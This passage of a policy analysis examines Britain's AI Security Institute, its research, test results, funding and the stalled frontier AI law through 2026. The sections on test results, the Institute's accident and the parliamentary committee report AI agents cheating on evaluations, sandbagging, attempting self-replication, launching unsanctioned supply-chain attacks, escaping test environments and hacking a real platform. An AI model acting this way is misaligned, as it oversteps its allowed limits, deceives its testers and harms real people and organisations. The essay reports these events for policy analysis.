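Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, makes the fullest case that Britain turned away from safety in 2025 to align itself with new American priorities. She gives Britain credit for the summits, Bengio's report and the idea of a safety institute, but writes that the British and American institutes "now focus only on security risks". She takes AI security to mean protecting AI systems from attackers and malicious users, and AI safety to cover the whole range of intended and unintended harm to people and society.

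As part of her evidence, she found that the Institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and removed references to "unequal outcomes" and to harm to "individual welfare". She regards this as part of a joint British and American effort to erase the language of AI safety. On the American side, officials told scientists working with the renamed institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of its members. She fears that if governments stop studying a risk, people will go on calling it speculative for lack of evidence.

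Ministers and the Institute's chair replied, in effect, that nothing important had changed. Kyle said the Institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". Ian Hogarth, the chair, said the Institute's focus "from the start has been on security". In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) added that other parts of his department were addressing bias through work on AI assurance and a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also told her that some risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the government could not ignore them.

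These replies are partly wrong. A year earlier Hogarth had announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the Institute's work on societal impacts, which is hard to reconcile with a team concerned only with security from the start. Kyle's programme on fairness funds remedies for bias, but he did not tell Onwurah who would now test frontier models for it. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Birtwistle accepted that national security was an essential duty but said somebody still had to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. He also warned, in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that neglecting bias could turn the public against the technology. That ought to have worried the government, because its case for safety had always rested on public trust.

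Rachovitsa's claim that only security risks remained is also wrong by her own definition, under which an AI system that resists its operators' control with no attacker involved is a safety problem. The Institute kept working on this problem. In March, less than a month after the renaming, it published its approach to loss of control, and it lists alignment and control among its research areas. "Societal resilience" is also weaker evidence than she suggests, because Clifford had already used the phrase in January, before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. But the new wording does reflect a change in focus. The Institute now asks how society can withstand disruption as AI spreads through critical sectors, which is a different question from whom AI treats unfairly.

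Much of the disagreement is about what Britain had been promoting. Rachovitsa judges it by a broad idea of safety that includes rights and fairness, and by that standard Britain retreated in February 2025. But its campaign had never been that broad. In 2023 unions and campaigners had written to Sunak to complain that he was neglecting these subjects. If the norm was that states should guard against catastrophic harm from frontier AI, the Institute kept doing its part of the work, and the damage was mainly diplomatic. Other governments saw Britain stay out of the summit statement alongside the United States, whose vice-president had dismissed AI safety, and then saw it remove "safety", the word it had used to recruit them, from the Institute's name.

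### Growth, grave risks and Washington

An economic motive explains the Action Plan best. Starmer's government commissioned it four months before Trump won the American election and published it a week before he took office, so the turn towards growth cannot have been a response to him. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* also interpreted the refusal and the renaming as signs that Britain would rely on unregulated innovation. Kyle's argument in Munich, that businesses would use AI only if they trusted it, fits this motive quite well. Ministers had made the same argument in the 2023 white paper.

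Signing the Paris declaration could have hurt the British economy mainly by annoying the United States, so a wish for growth explains Britain's refusal only if Britain was also trying to avoid that. The signatories promised to help innovation thrive and accepted no new rules, and France signed while announcing far more investment than Britain had announced.

Kyle preferred to explain the new name as a sign that the Institute was concentrating on the gravest risks. There is a good argument for that focus. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that a single summit on extreme risks, inclusion and economic growth would produce weak results on all three. He recommended a separate, technical process for the most advanced models. It would need American support, and he expected Washington to find a narrow programme less threatening than broad regulation. On this view, the new name could still serve the cause of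 AI safety. Norm entrepreneurs often rename things to win over a reluctant audience, and the United States was the one Britain most needed to keep.

The new remit does not quite match that argument, because fraud and images of child abuse, though serious crimes, are not catastrophic risks in the sense used at Bletchley. Kyle added them while removing bias, which suggests that he chose subjects partly by whether they sounded like security, and not only by how grave they were. The word "security" may also mislead. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compared a focus on misuse alone to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. The Institute's research was not limited to misuse, but a minister abroad who read only the press release might well have thought it was.

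The evidence for American influence is circumstantial. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentions earlier reports that Britain would not sign after the United States objected to the wording. Trump was imposing tariffs on steel that week, and the BBC understood that Britain would not immediately retaliate because it wanted to keep good relations with his administration. Trump's officials most disliked AI policy on bias and free speech, the two subjects that Kyle ruled out. Rachovitsa cites an American executive order calling for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

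Kyle and Vance disagreed sharply about catastrophic risk, though. Britain also signed an agreement on sustainability in Paris, although the environment was reportedly one of the subjects the Americans objected to. Britain renamed its institute first, too. The American institute kept the word "safety" in its name until June, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. British ministers may have anticipated what the American government wanted, but they were not copying a decision it had already made.

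Most likely, Starmer's government had already put growth first, wanted to avoid a quarrel with Trump, and chose a description of the Institute's work that the new administration could accept. American politics probably influenced the timing of the refusal and the wording of the new remit more than the Institute's research, which continued much as before in the areas most important to the Bletchley campaign.

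In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum covering AI, nuclear power and quantum computing. It provided for the British and American AI institutes to keep working together, and American technology companies announced more than £30 billion of investment in Britain the same week. Ministers could cite the deal as a benefit of staying close to Washington, but the American side suspended it in December in a dispute over trade.

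## What the renamed institute did, 2025 to 2026

Rachovitsa took the AI Security Institute's new name as a sign that Britain was turning away from safety, but Kyle insisted that the work would stay the same. By late 2026 the Institute had new funding, about three times as many technical staff as in 2024 and far more published work on loss of control than before the renaming. If ministers had been retreating from the Bletchley campaign, they would probably have cut the Institute's money and staff, as earlier ministers did with Hague's initiative on sexual violence, and its researchers would probably have dropped their work on loss of control.

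### Research before and after

The AI Security Institute's running list of its posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes about 25 from the year before the renaming and about 70 from the twenty months after it. Only one or two of the earlier posts dealt mainly with loss of control, compared with at least 15 of the later ones. The count is crude, because it treats a short announcement and a major study alike, and because in 2024 the Institute was too new to have published much on any subject.

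| Subject | Main output before February 2025 | Main output since |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Short hacking challenges; joint tests with the Americans | Simulated attacks with many steps; evaluations of named models |
| Chemistry and biology | Sets of questions, with a few experts for comparison | Laboratory instructions, a study of non-experts, tests of biological AI tools |
| Loss of control | Plans for "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe | Tests of self-replication, sabotage and escape from test environments |
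| Alignment | No dedicated post | The Alignment Project; tests of whether models misbehave |
| Effects on society | A study of whether people want human-like AI; research grants | Persuasion, elections, flattery and work; nothing on bias |

Ministers continued to describe the Institute's remit as including loss of control. In October 2025, Baroness Lloyd answered a question about the Institute's powers and listed "risks from autonomous systems" beside cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Three months later, a minister told the House of Lords that one of the Institute's priorities was to track abilities that could help AI evade human control.

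The work on society changed more. As Kyle had promised, the Institute stopped examining bias, but its researchers studied whether chatbots misinform voters, whether the phrasing of a question makes a model more likely to flatter the user, and whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when asked. In December 2025 they published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. The study had more than 76,000 participants, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by Beaumont (2025), then the Institute's director.

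Little of this concerns weapons or hackers, and the Institute also kept some of the vocabulary that Rachovitsa thought it had abandoned. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, still listed "societal impacts" among the organisation's subjects and described it as "dedicated to AI safety and security research". Her complaint about fairness still stands, because no public body appears to have taken over testing frontier models for discrimination.

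### The Alignment Project

Alignment means making AI systems do what their developers intend. The Institute supports outside research on it through the Alignment Project, a consortium of funders. In January 2026 the consortium was distributing £15 million, according to the minister's speech in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In February the Institute announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought the total to £27 million. If all of that went to the first 60, the average grant would be £450,000. The Institute had earlier given 20 teams grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting society from AI risks.

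The Institute's funding of research on AI systems that misbehave without any attacker is the part of its work hardest to reconcile with a retreat from safety. A government that worried only about terrorists, fraudsters and foreign spies would have little reason to pay for such research. The Institute chose the first projects only in 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

Some supporters of the Institute doubt that it should give grants at all. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that it should concentrate on what it alone can do and avoid becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its most important asset and it could easily overstretch them.

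### Two years of test results

Until December 2025, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report combined two years of tests on more than 30 models. Staff normally ran each task ten times on each model, then plotted the best score that any model had achieved by a given date. They did not aim to compare companies, so the report shows how fast the technology is advancing but not whose model is the most dangerous. The Institute had not announced a second edition by late October 2026.

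| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Apprentice" cybersecurity tasks solved | Just over 10%, early 2024 | 50% |
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Biology questions, relative to experts with doctorates | 40% below, 2022 | 60% above |
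| Tests of self-replication | 5%, 2023 | 60% |

The biology comparison is less dramatic than it looks, because the questions were very hard and the experts themselves scored only 38 per cent. In a more useful study, the Institute asked people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan as those who had only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. British officials had written in 2023 that nobody had tested whether a language model would help an attacker more than a web search, and this study provides a partial answer. But writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, and models still failed at some related design work when they had to do it all alone.

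The self-replication tests measured whether a model could perform simplified versions of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers. Models could also deliberately do badly on a test when told to, which is known as sandbagging. But the AI Security Institute had seen no model attempt either without prompting, so its findings at the end of 2025 concerned models' abilities rather than their inclinations.

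The Institute also tests companies' safeguards and the methods people use to oversee AI, and it has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has examined.

### The models of 2026

Most of the evaluations that drew attention in 2026 concerned cyber-attacks. Early in the year, the Institute tested seven models on two "cyber ranges", artificial computer networks in which an attacker must complete a long series of steps. These tests are closer to real hacking than a single puzzle is, because an early mistake can ruin all the later steps.

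That spring Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos, too dangerous to release. The British institute was the only organisation outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess the model's safety, according to CEPA, and it published an evaluation within a week. CEPA described the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. In its own, more restrained summary, the institute reported continued improvement on hacking puzzles and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks. Soon afterwards it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from beginning to end.

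Progress had also become faster. In the Trends Report, the Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, it estimated a doubling "every few months" for a narrower set of tasks, and recent models had improved faster than the trend.

These measurements have become harder to make. A model given more computing time can try more approaches, so a tester who sets a low limit may wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability. The Institute warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). That month it also reported that models had cheated in every one of its evaluations of cyber abilities. A tester who does not notice the cheating may credit a model with a skill it never used.

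The Institute also tested models that anyone can download, and found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. After a new ability appears in a closed model, Britain may therefore have less than half a year to prepare before it is freely available.

By September the Institute was reporting on models' inclinations as well. It found that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. In such an attack, the intruder tampers with software or services that the real target relies on. The Institute named the model, whereas in 2024 it had used colours as code names to conceal which models it tested.

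### The Institute's own accident

The Institute also lost control of AI agents it was testing. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, agents took what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The Institute disclosed the incident and, on 1 October, described changes to its security. On 23 October it published an inquiry into why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack.

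The Institute had a warning in April, when staff put an AI agent in an isolated environment on their research platform. Despite their precautions, the agent worked out the Institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the organisation's recent research. The Institute published that result too.

The accident weakened the Institute's claim to be a model for others, because the Institute asks companies to contain dangerous systems and had failed to contain one itself. The accident also gave it first-hand evidence of a danger that the Trends Report had described only as a set of growing abilities. The Institute deserves credit for publishing an account, because no law required AI companies to report similar incidents to the British government.

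### Money and staff

The Institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By the time DSIT published its annual report for 2025–26, the Institute had more than 100 technical staff, though this figure may include engineers whom the earlier one left out.

In the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, ministers gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million, partly for developing technical standards.

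That £120 million was part of a larger package in the Budget of 28 October 2026. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists the sums for other bodies and programmes: £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for AI-assisted cyber defence, £40 million for a unit to detect and respond to rogue AI agents, and £24 million for cyber security in public services. Together with the Institute's share, these come to £479 million, which is probably most of the £500 million that Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, later said the Budget had put into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). About a quarter of the £500 million was for the Institute.

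The government still committed more money to growth. The £240 million was 12 per cent of the £2 billion that ministers set aside in 2025 for Clifford's action plan, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British companies, could spend up to £500 million. But the government had promised in 2023 to keep funding the Institute, and the next government, from a different party, kept funding it under its new name. Measured by budgets and staffing, British support for this part of the campaign lasted much better than support for Hague's campaign.

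### Standing abroad

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several national institutes and independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere now run their tests on Inspect, the Institute's free testing software. Australia set up its own institute on the voluntary British model, according to ITPro's *Reports*, and signed an agreement with the British one in May 2026. Germany, which had stayed out of the international network, issued a joint statement with Britain on AI safety and security a month later.

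Technical work with the Americans also continued after the political changes in Washington. In September 2025 NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made specific security improvements after joint research by the American and British institutes. No public record shows that the joint tests of 2024 had led to such improvements. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an AI model that trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks.

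Setting international standards is harder than supplying software. Writing for CEPA, a policy fellow funded by Google presented the British institute as ahead of its rivals but described a crowded field. Japan was leading a G7 project on AI safety, the EU hoped that its AI Act would become a global benchmark, and the UN's scientific panel had issued its own principles. Leading figures at two companies that gave the British institute early access looked to the United States for standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for an American-led forum on standards, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, supported the creation of an American standards body.

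The spread of Inspect is better evidence of the Institute's technical reputation than that its users agree with Britain about catastrophic risk, because they can use the software to test almost anything.

### Is it fit for purpose?

On 23 October 2026, the day the Institute published the inquiry into its own accident, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the Institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. The question had become more urgent a month earlier, when the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days.

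The Institute's access had seemed secure a few months earlier. In June a government minister told the House of Lords that the Institute was one of a handful of organisations that had been able to examine both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release. A peer replied that President Trump had since given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off access to both models for anyone who was not an American citizen.

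Critics' main objection is still that the Institute depends on companies' consent. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called its work "invaluable" but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the Institute and a company disagree about a danger. The last weakness is the most serious, because even perfect access would not fix it. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute had renewed its call for legal powers, this time proposing a dedicated regulator to hold them (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)).

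The second objection is that the Institute is too close to the companies. When it was renamed, the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned that evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". The partnerships have multiplied since. The Institute has research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and the government's general agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere commit those companies to working with it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered the government's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in free use of their models. The laboratory is separate from the Institute, but the same ministers are responsible for keeping both on friendly terms with the companies.

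The Institute published unwelcome findings on GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the companies had not captured it, but outsiders still cannot tell what it chose to leave out. Parliament has had some trouble finding out more. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request to meet in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

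Defenders answer that the closeness makes the work possible. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that close collaboration with developers allowed both sides to share information, and that the Institute's tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities. According to CEPA, the Institute found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. Defenders argue that if the Institute could fine a company or block a release, lawyers would decide what its testers saw, and the company might then share too little for the Institute's more thorough tests.

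This is plausible but untested, because the Institute has never had such powers. It is also an argument against making the Institute itself a regulator, not against having one. A separate regulator could make the decisions while the Institute kept testing. But companies would soon learn whether the Institute passed its findings to the regulator. They might become just as guarded if it did, but otherwise the regulator would lose its best source of evidence.

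The events of September fit neither side's case well. The companies still had confidence in the Institute, so goodwill alone was not enough to protect its access. A British law might not have protected it either, since companies based in the United States would have had to choose between a British legal duty and a White House request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the Institute should rely less on seeing models first, and should help certify private British testing firms and develop ways of verifying AI systems and tracing what agents do. It could do much of that work without any company's permission, though ministers would have to widen its remit.

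## The domestic law that was promised, 2024 to 2026

When one state asks others to accept a restraint, they are likely to check whether it has accepted the restraint itself. A law is better evidence than a speech that a government believes its own warnings, because a law takes up parliamentary time, may annoy companies and is awkward to repeal. Other countries can also borrow from the law's text and learn from how it works in practice.

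The test fits Britain imperfectly, since nearly all the companies that a British law on frontier models would bind are foreign. Britain would still be making a real sacrifice, because it would risk losing investment or early access to models. Ministers from both main parties have said since 2024 that they might accept that risk, but by early December 2026 Britain had no law on the safety of frontier models.

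### From a conditional promise to a firm one

In February 2024 Sunak's government published its response to the consultation on the March 2023 white paper. Ministers kept their system of sector regulators, gave those regulators £10 million to build up their skills and asked the main ones to publish plans for AI by the end of April. But they now accepted that, while a regulator can control what a bank or a hospital does with AI, no sector regulator is responsible for the companies that build general-purpose models, which can cause harm in many sectors at once. Ministers expected that every country would eventually have to legislate, once people understood the risks better.

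The government said it would consider binding rules only if existing safeguards were no longer adequate and it had found a targeted way to reduce the risk. It did not say how it would decide that safeguards were inadequate, so a minister could always say it was too early for binding rules.

Some MPs soon thought the safeguards were failing. In the spring of 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the AI Safety Institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models for testing before release. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. This would have required no legislation, and it might have worked on firms that cared about their reputation for safety.

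In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour dropped the conditions and promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament made creating such images a crime in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but the promised regulation of AI companies has made no progress.

The new government's first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024, weakened the promise of a law. It said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but the list of planned laws included no AI bill. That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, still expected to legislate within a year. He wanted to turn the companies' voluntary agreements into legal duties and make the Institute a body at arm's length from ministers.

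### Why the bill did not come

In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared the bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year because Kyle wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright. Peers had just fought the government for months over whether AI companies could train their models on artists' work without permission.

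One of these is a reason to regulate less, and the other is a reason to write a bigger bill. The second probably did more damage in practice. A short bill on a few frontier developers would have had few opponents, whereas a bill that also settled copyright would involve publishers, musicians, film-makers and every company that trains a model. In mid-2025, a year after the promise, Ritchie and colleagues still favoured a narrower approach, in which a flexible regulator working from broad principles would oversee only the most advanced development.

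Ministers had still produced no such bill by the following session of Parliament. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a member of the House of Lords complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but hesitating over AI safety. The peer said this "regulatory squeamishness" arose partly because private companies, rather than government laboratories, were developing AI. The peer added that the US government feared falling behind China and the UK government feared harming growth.

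Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that summer, sent mixed signals. On 20 July he promoted Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who would now attend Cabinet. AI was therefore gaining status by the measure that had counted against Hague's campaign on sexual violence, the rank of the minister in charge. But Burnham also abolished the technology department, the natural place to draft an AI bill. In September ministers admitted that parts of it had still not been reassigned, according to Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. A month later senior officials told MPs that the government had not decided how or when to act, according to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chaired the session, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

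### Bills from outside the government

Members of either House can introduce bills of their own, but these rarely become law unless ministers give them parliamentary time. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, has made the most persistent attempt to legislate on AI this way. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Businesses that develop or use AI would have to appoint an officer responsible for its safe and ethical use, and anyone training a model would have to give the Authority a record of the data and intellectual property used. The House of Lords passed the bill in May 2024, days before Sunak called the election, and it fell when Parliament dissolved. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, without government support.

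Tim Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who had attacked the 2023 white paper, introduced a separate bill in 2024 on automated decisions by public bodies. Neither his bill nor Holmes's was mainly about catastrophic risk. Holmes's Authority might have come to administer rules on frontier models, but Holmes's bill set no threshold of danger and gave nobody a specific power to hold back a model's release.

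### The Council of Europe convention

Britain has signed one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU signed that day. States that join must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the risks and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them.

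The treaty is binding, but it does little to limit frontier AI. It requires no particular test and sets no limit on a model's capabilities. It excludes national defence and does not oblige states to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each state must apply the convention to public bodies, but for private companies it may either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". Research on systems not yet available for use is also mostly exempt, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. Much of the worry about loss of control concerns systems at this stage.

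Signing also did not make the treaty binding on Britain. The government must first lay it before Parliament and then ratify it, and a year after signing, it had not ratified the treaty. The convention takes effect only once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Britain therefore gained some credit for signing without having to change its law.

### A rights bill and a single regulator

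The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. It had opened its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. The report's examples were harms already happening: sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disadvantage ethnic minorities most, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause.

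The Joint Committee on Human Rights argued in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that British law puts responsibility for AI in the wrong place. Most of the laws that might cover an AI system apply when someone uses it, so they fall on the employer or council that bought it. The buyer often cannot see how the system works, while the developer can pass liability down the supply chain by contract. The committee also said that regulators cannot test systems before release or block releases they consider too dangerous.

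The committee proposed a single AI bill covering the whole supply chain. Low-risk systems would carry light duties. Developers, suppliers and users would each have to investigate and prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, in proportion to their role and the severity of the risk. Parliament would ban some uses, and other high-risk uses would need approval in advance. A new independent regulator would write codes of practice, take complaints and punish offenders. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations, including a ban on systems that infer people's emotions.

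This plan resembles the EU's approach more than the one Britain took to Bletchley Park, and it would deal with many of the subjects that unions and campaigners had accused Sunak of neglecting. Ministers had not produced a short bill in two years, so a large one covering prisons, workplaces, policing and privacy would probably take longer. A regulator that graded systems by their effect on individual rights might also give little attention to a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help someone make a weapon.

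### The ten gaps

The second committee, the Commons technology committee chaired by Chi Onwurah, started from frontier models. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Onwurah wrote to Narayan about the incident in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what rules existed for reporting such incidents, whether they were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In October Byrne's committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety, then put their evidence to the companies.

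The report, "Guardrails for growth", followed on 18 November and listed ten gaps in the British system. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that the government, answerable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts. Three of the gaps relate most directly to the Institute's work.

The first of these is access, where the committee identified a lack of statutory powers. A law to fix this would have to give a public body the right to demand access to a model. It would also have to specify how deep that access must go, and whether testers could see models that a company uses internally and may never sell.

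The committee wants a legal duty to report incidents. British ministers currently depend on the company or the press to learn of an agent's escape from a test environment abroad. A useful duty would define an incident, set a reporting deadline and include near misses, since an agent's near escape is informative even if it did no harm. This duty would burden companies less than the other remedies, because they could release a model and report afterwards.

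The committee also found that no public authority can restrict or halt the deployment of a dangerous model. Such a power would let a minister or regulator order the company to withhold the model from British customers or limit what it can do. The power would be hard to use without agreed thresholds, which makes the committee's first gap, the missing definition of harm and acceptable risk, especially important. It would also do little about models that people have already downloaded, and the committee treated such irreversible releases as a separate gap requiring stronger safeguards.

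The remaining gaps concern independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, controls on training and internal use, liability, and protection for whistleblowers. Controls on internal use matter because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a power that covered only releases would not have stopped them.

The committee called for a mix of targeted rules, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, and warned that each had limits if pursued alone.

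### What others already require

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to evaluate a model, fine its developer and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it from the EU market. California's SB-53 is less demanding. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but they do not need permission to release a model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires published safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Britain had asked companies for such plans before any of these laws existed, but at the end of 2026 it still did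 not require any of these measures.

### The case for waiting

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the fullest defence of this position on the BBC on 6 December 2026. He said that the leading developers are in the United States and China, that no single country could pass a law to control them, and that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it tried. He thought a legal requirement for independent testing before release would be counter-productive (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He argued that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He added that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

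Access to advanced models matters for defence as well as business. Reynolds pointed out that Britain needs them to deal with the threats that other advanced models create. Officials also worry that the Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain sets up a new regulator. Ministers would rather agree common safeguards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, although Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) notes that Burnham has kept open the option of acting before those talks end.

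Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right that states routinely do this with foreign goods. A New Jersey drug company, for example, needs approval to sell a medicine in Leeds. But his committee conceded that most of the leading models come from firms outside Britain's jurisdiction, and a condition of sale cannot easily control how a company in California trains a model or uses it internally. His argument is therefore much stronger for released models than for dangers that arise before release.

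The risk of losing access is also real, but it depends on what the law requires. Meta and Apple have both held back AI products from the EU, citing its rules on data and competition, and Britain is a smaller market. If companies had to obtain approval for every new model, they might well release them in Britain last. It seems less likely that a company would stop serving British customers to avoid sending the government an incident report that it already has to prepare for California. Reynolds's objection to mandatory testing therefore does not answer the committee's case for reporting.

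The claim that voluntary cooperation is enough has lost support inside the government. Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called for independent testing before release to become an established part of AI development, as safety assessment is in aviation and medicine. She also compared the Institute's £80 million a year with more than £2 trillion of annual spending on AI worldwide. She was asking for the practice that Reynolds did not want to make compulsory, though she did not call for a particular British law.

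Narayan also argued that existing law was sufficient. In September he said Britain had in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that Narayan was overstating the law, since copyright owners usually have to sue and infringement is unlikely to be a crime. When the picture agency Getty sued Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Even on Narayan's reading, copyright law would not stop a dangerous model trained abroad from being sold in Britain.

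The preference for international rules first is easier to defend. One common standard would be cheaper for companies than many national ones, and harder to avoid by relocating. But neither the EU nor California waited for one, and their laws now give negotiators something to compare. Waiting also weakens Britain's position when it asks other states to act. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that developers should report incidents rapidly and let independent experts check how they manage risk. Byrne, who published the exchange as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), replied that these principles echoed his committee's report. British law required neither, so a foreign minister could fairly ask why Britain had not legislated at home first.

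Some of the suspicion is about who influences the government. Matt Clifford had urged ministers in his 2025 plan to preserve companies' trust in any new law. He then took what Onwurah called a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, the public research funding agency. In her letter to Narayan, she called this a clear conflict of interest. It makes the decision to delay harder to defend, though it is not evidence that Clifford influenced that decision.

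The government's own amendments are also hard to reconcile with its case. In October ministers tabled a new clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described the clause as letting ministers regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect the companies and test their systems. Such a power would have little point if British law could not reach foreign developers. Ministers may see a difference between a power held in reserve for emergencies and a duty that applies to every release. The reserve power is less likely to drive companies away while it is unused. But companies cannot tell what conduct would trigger it, and it gives other governments no standard to adopt.

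## From the Delhi summit to a proposed G20 compact, 2026

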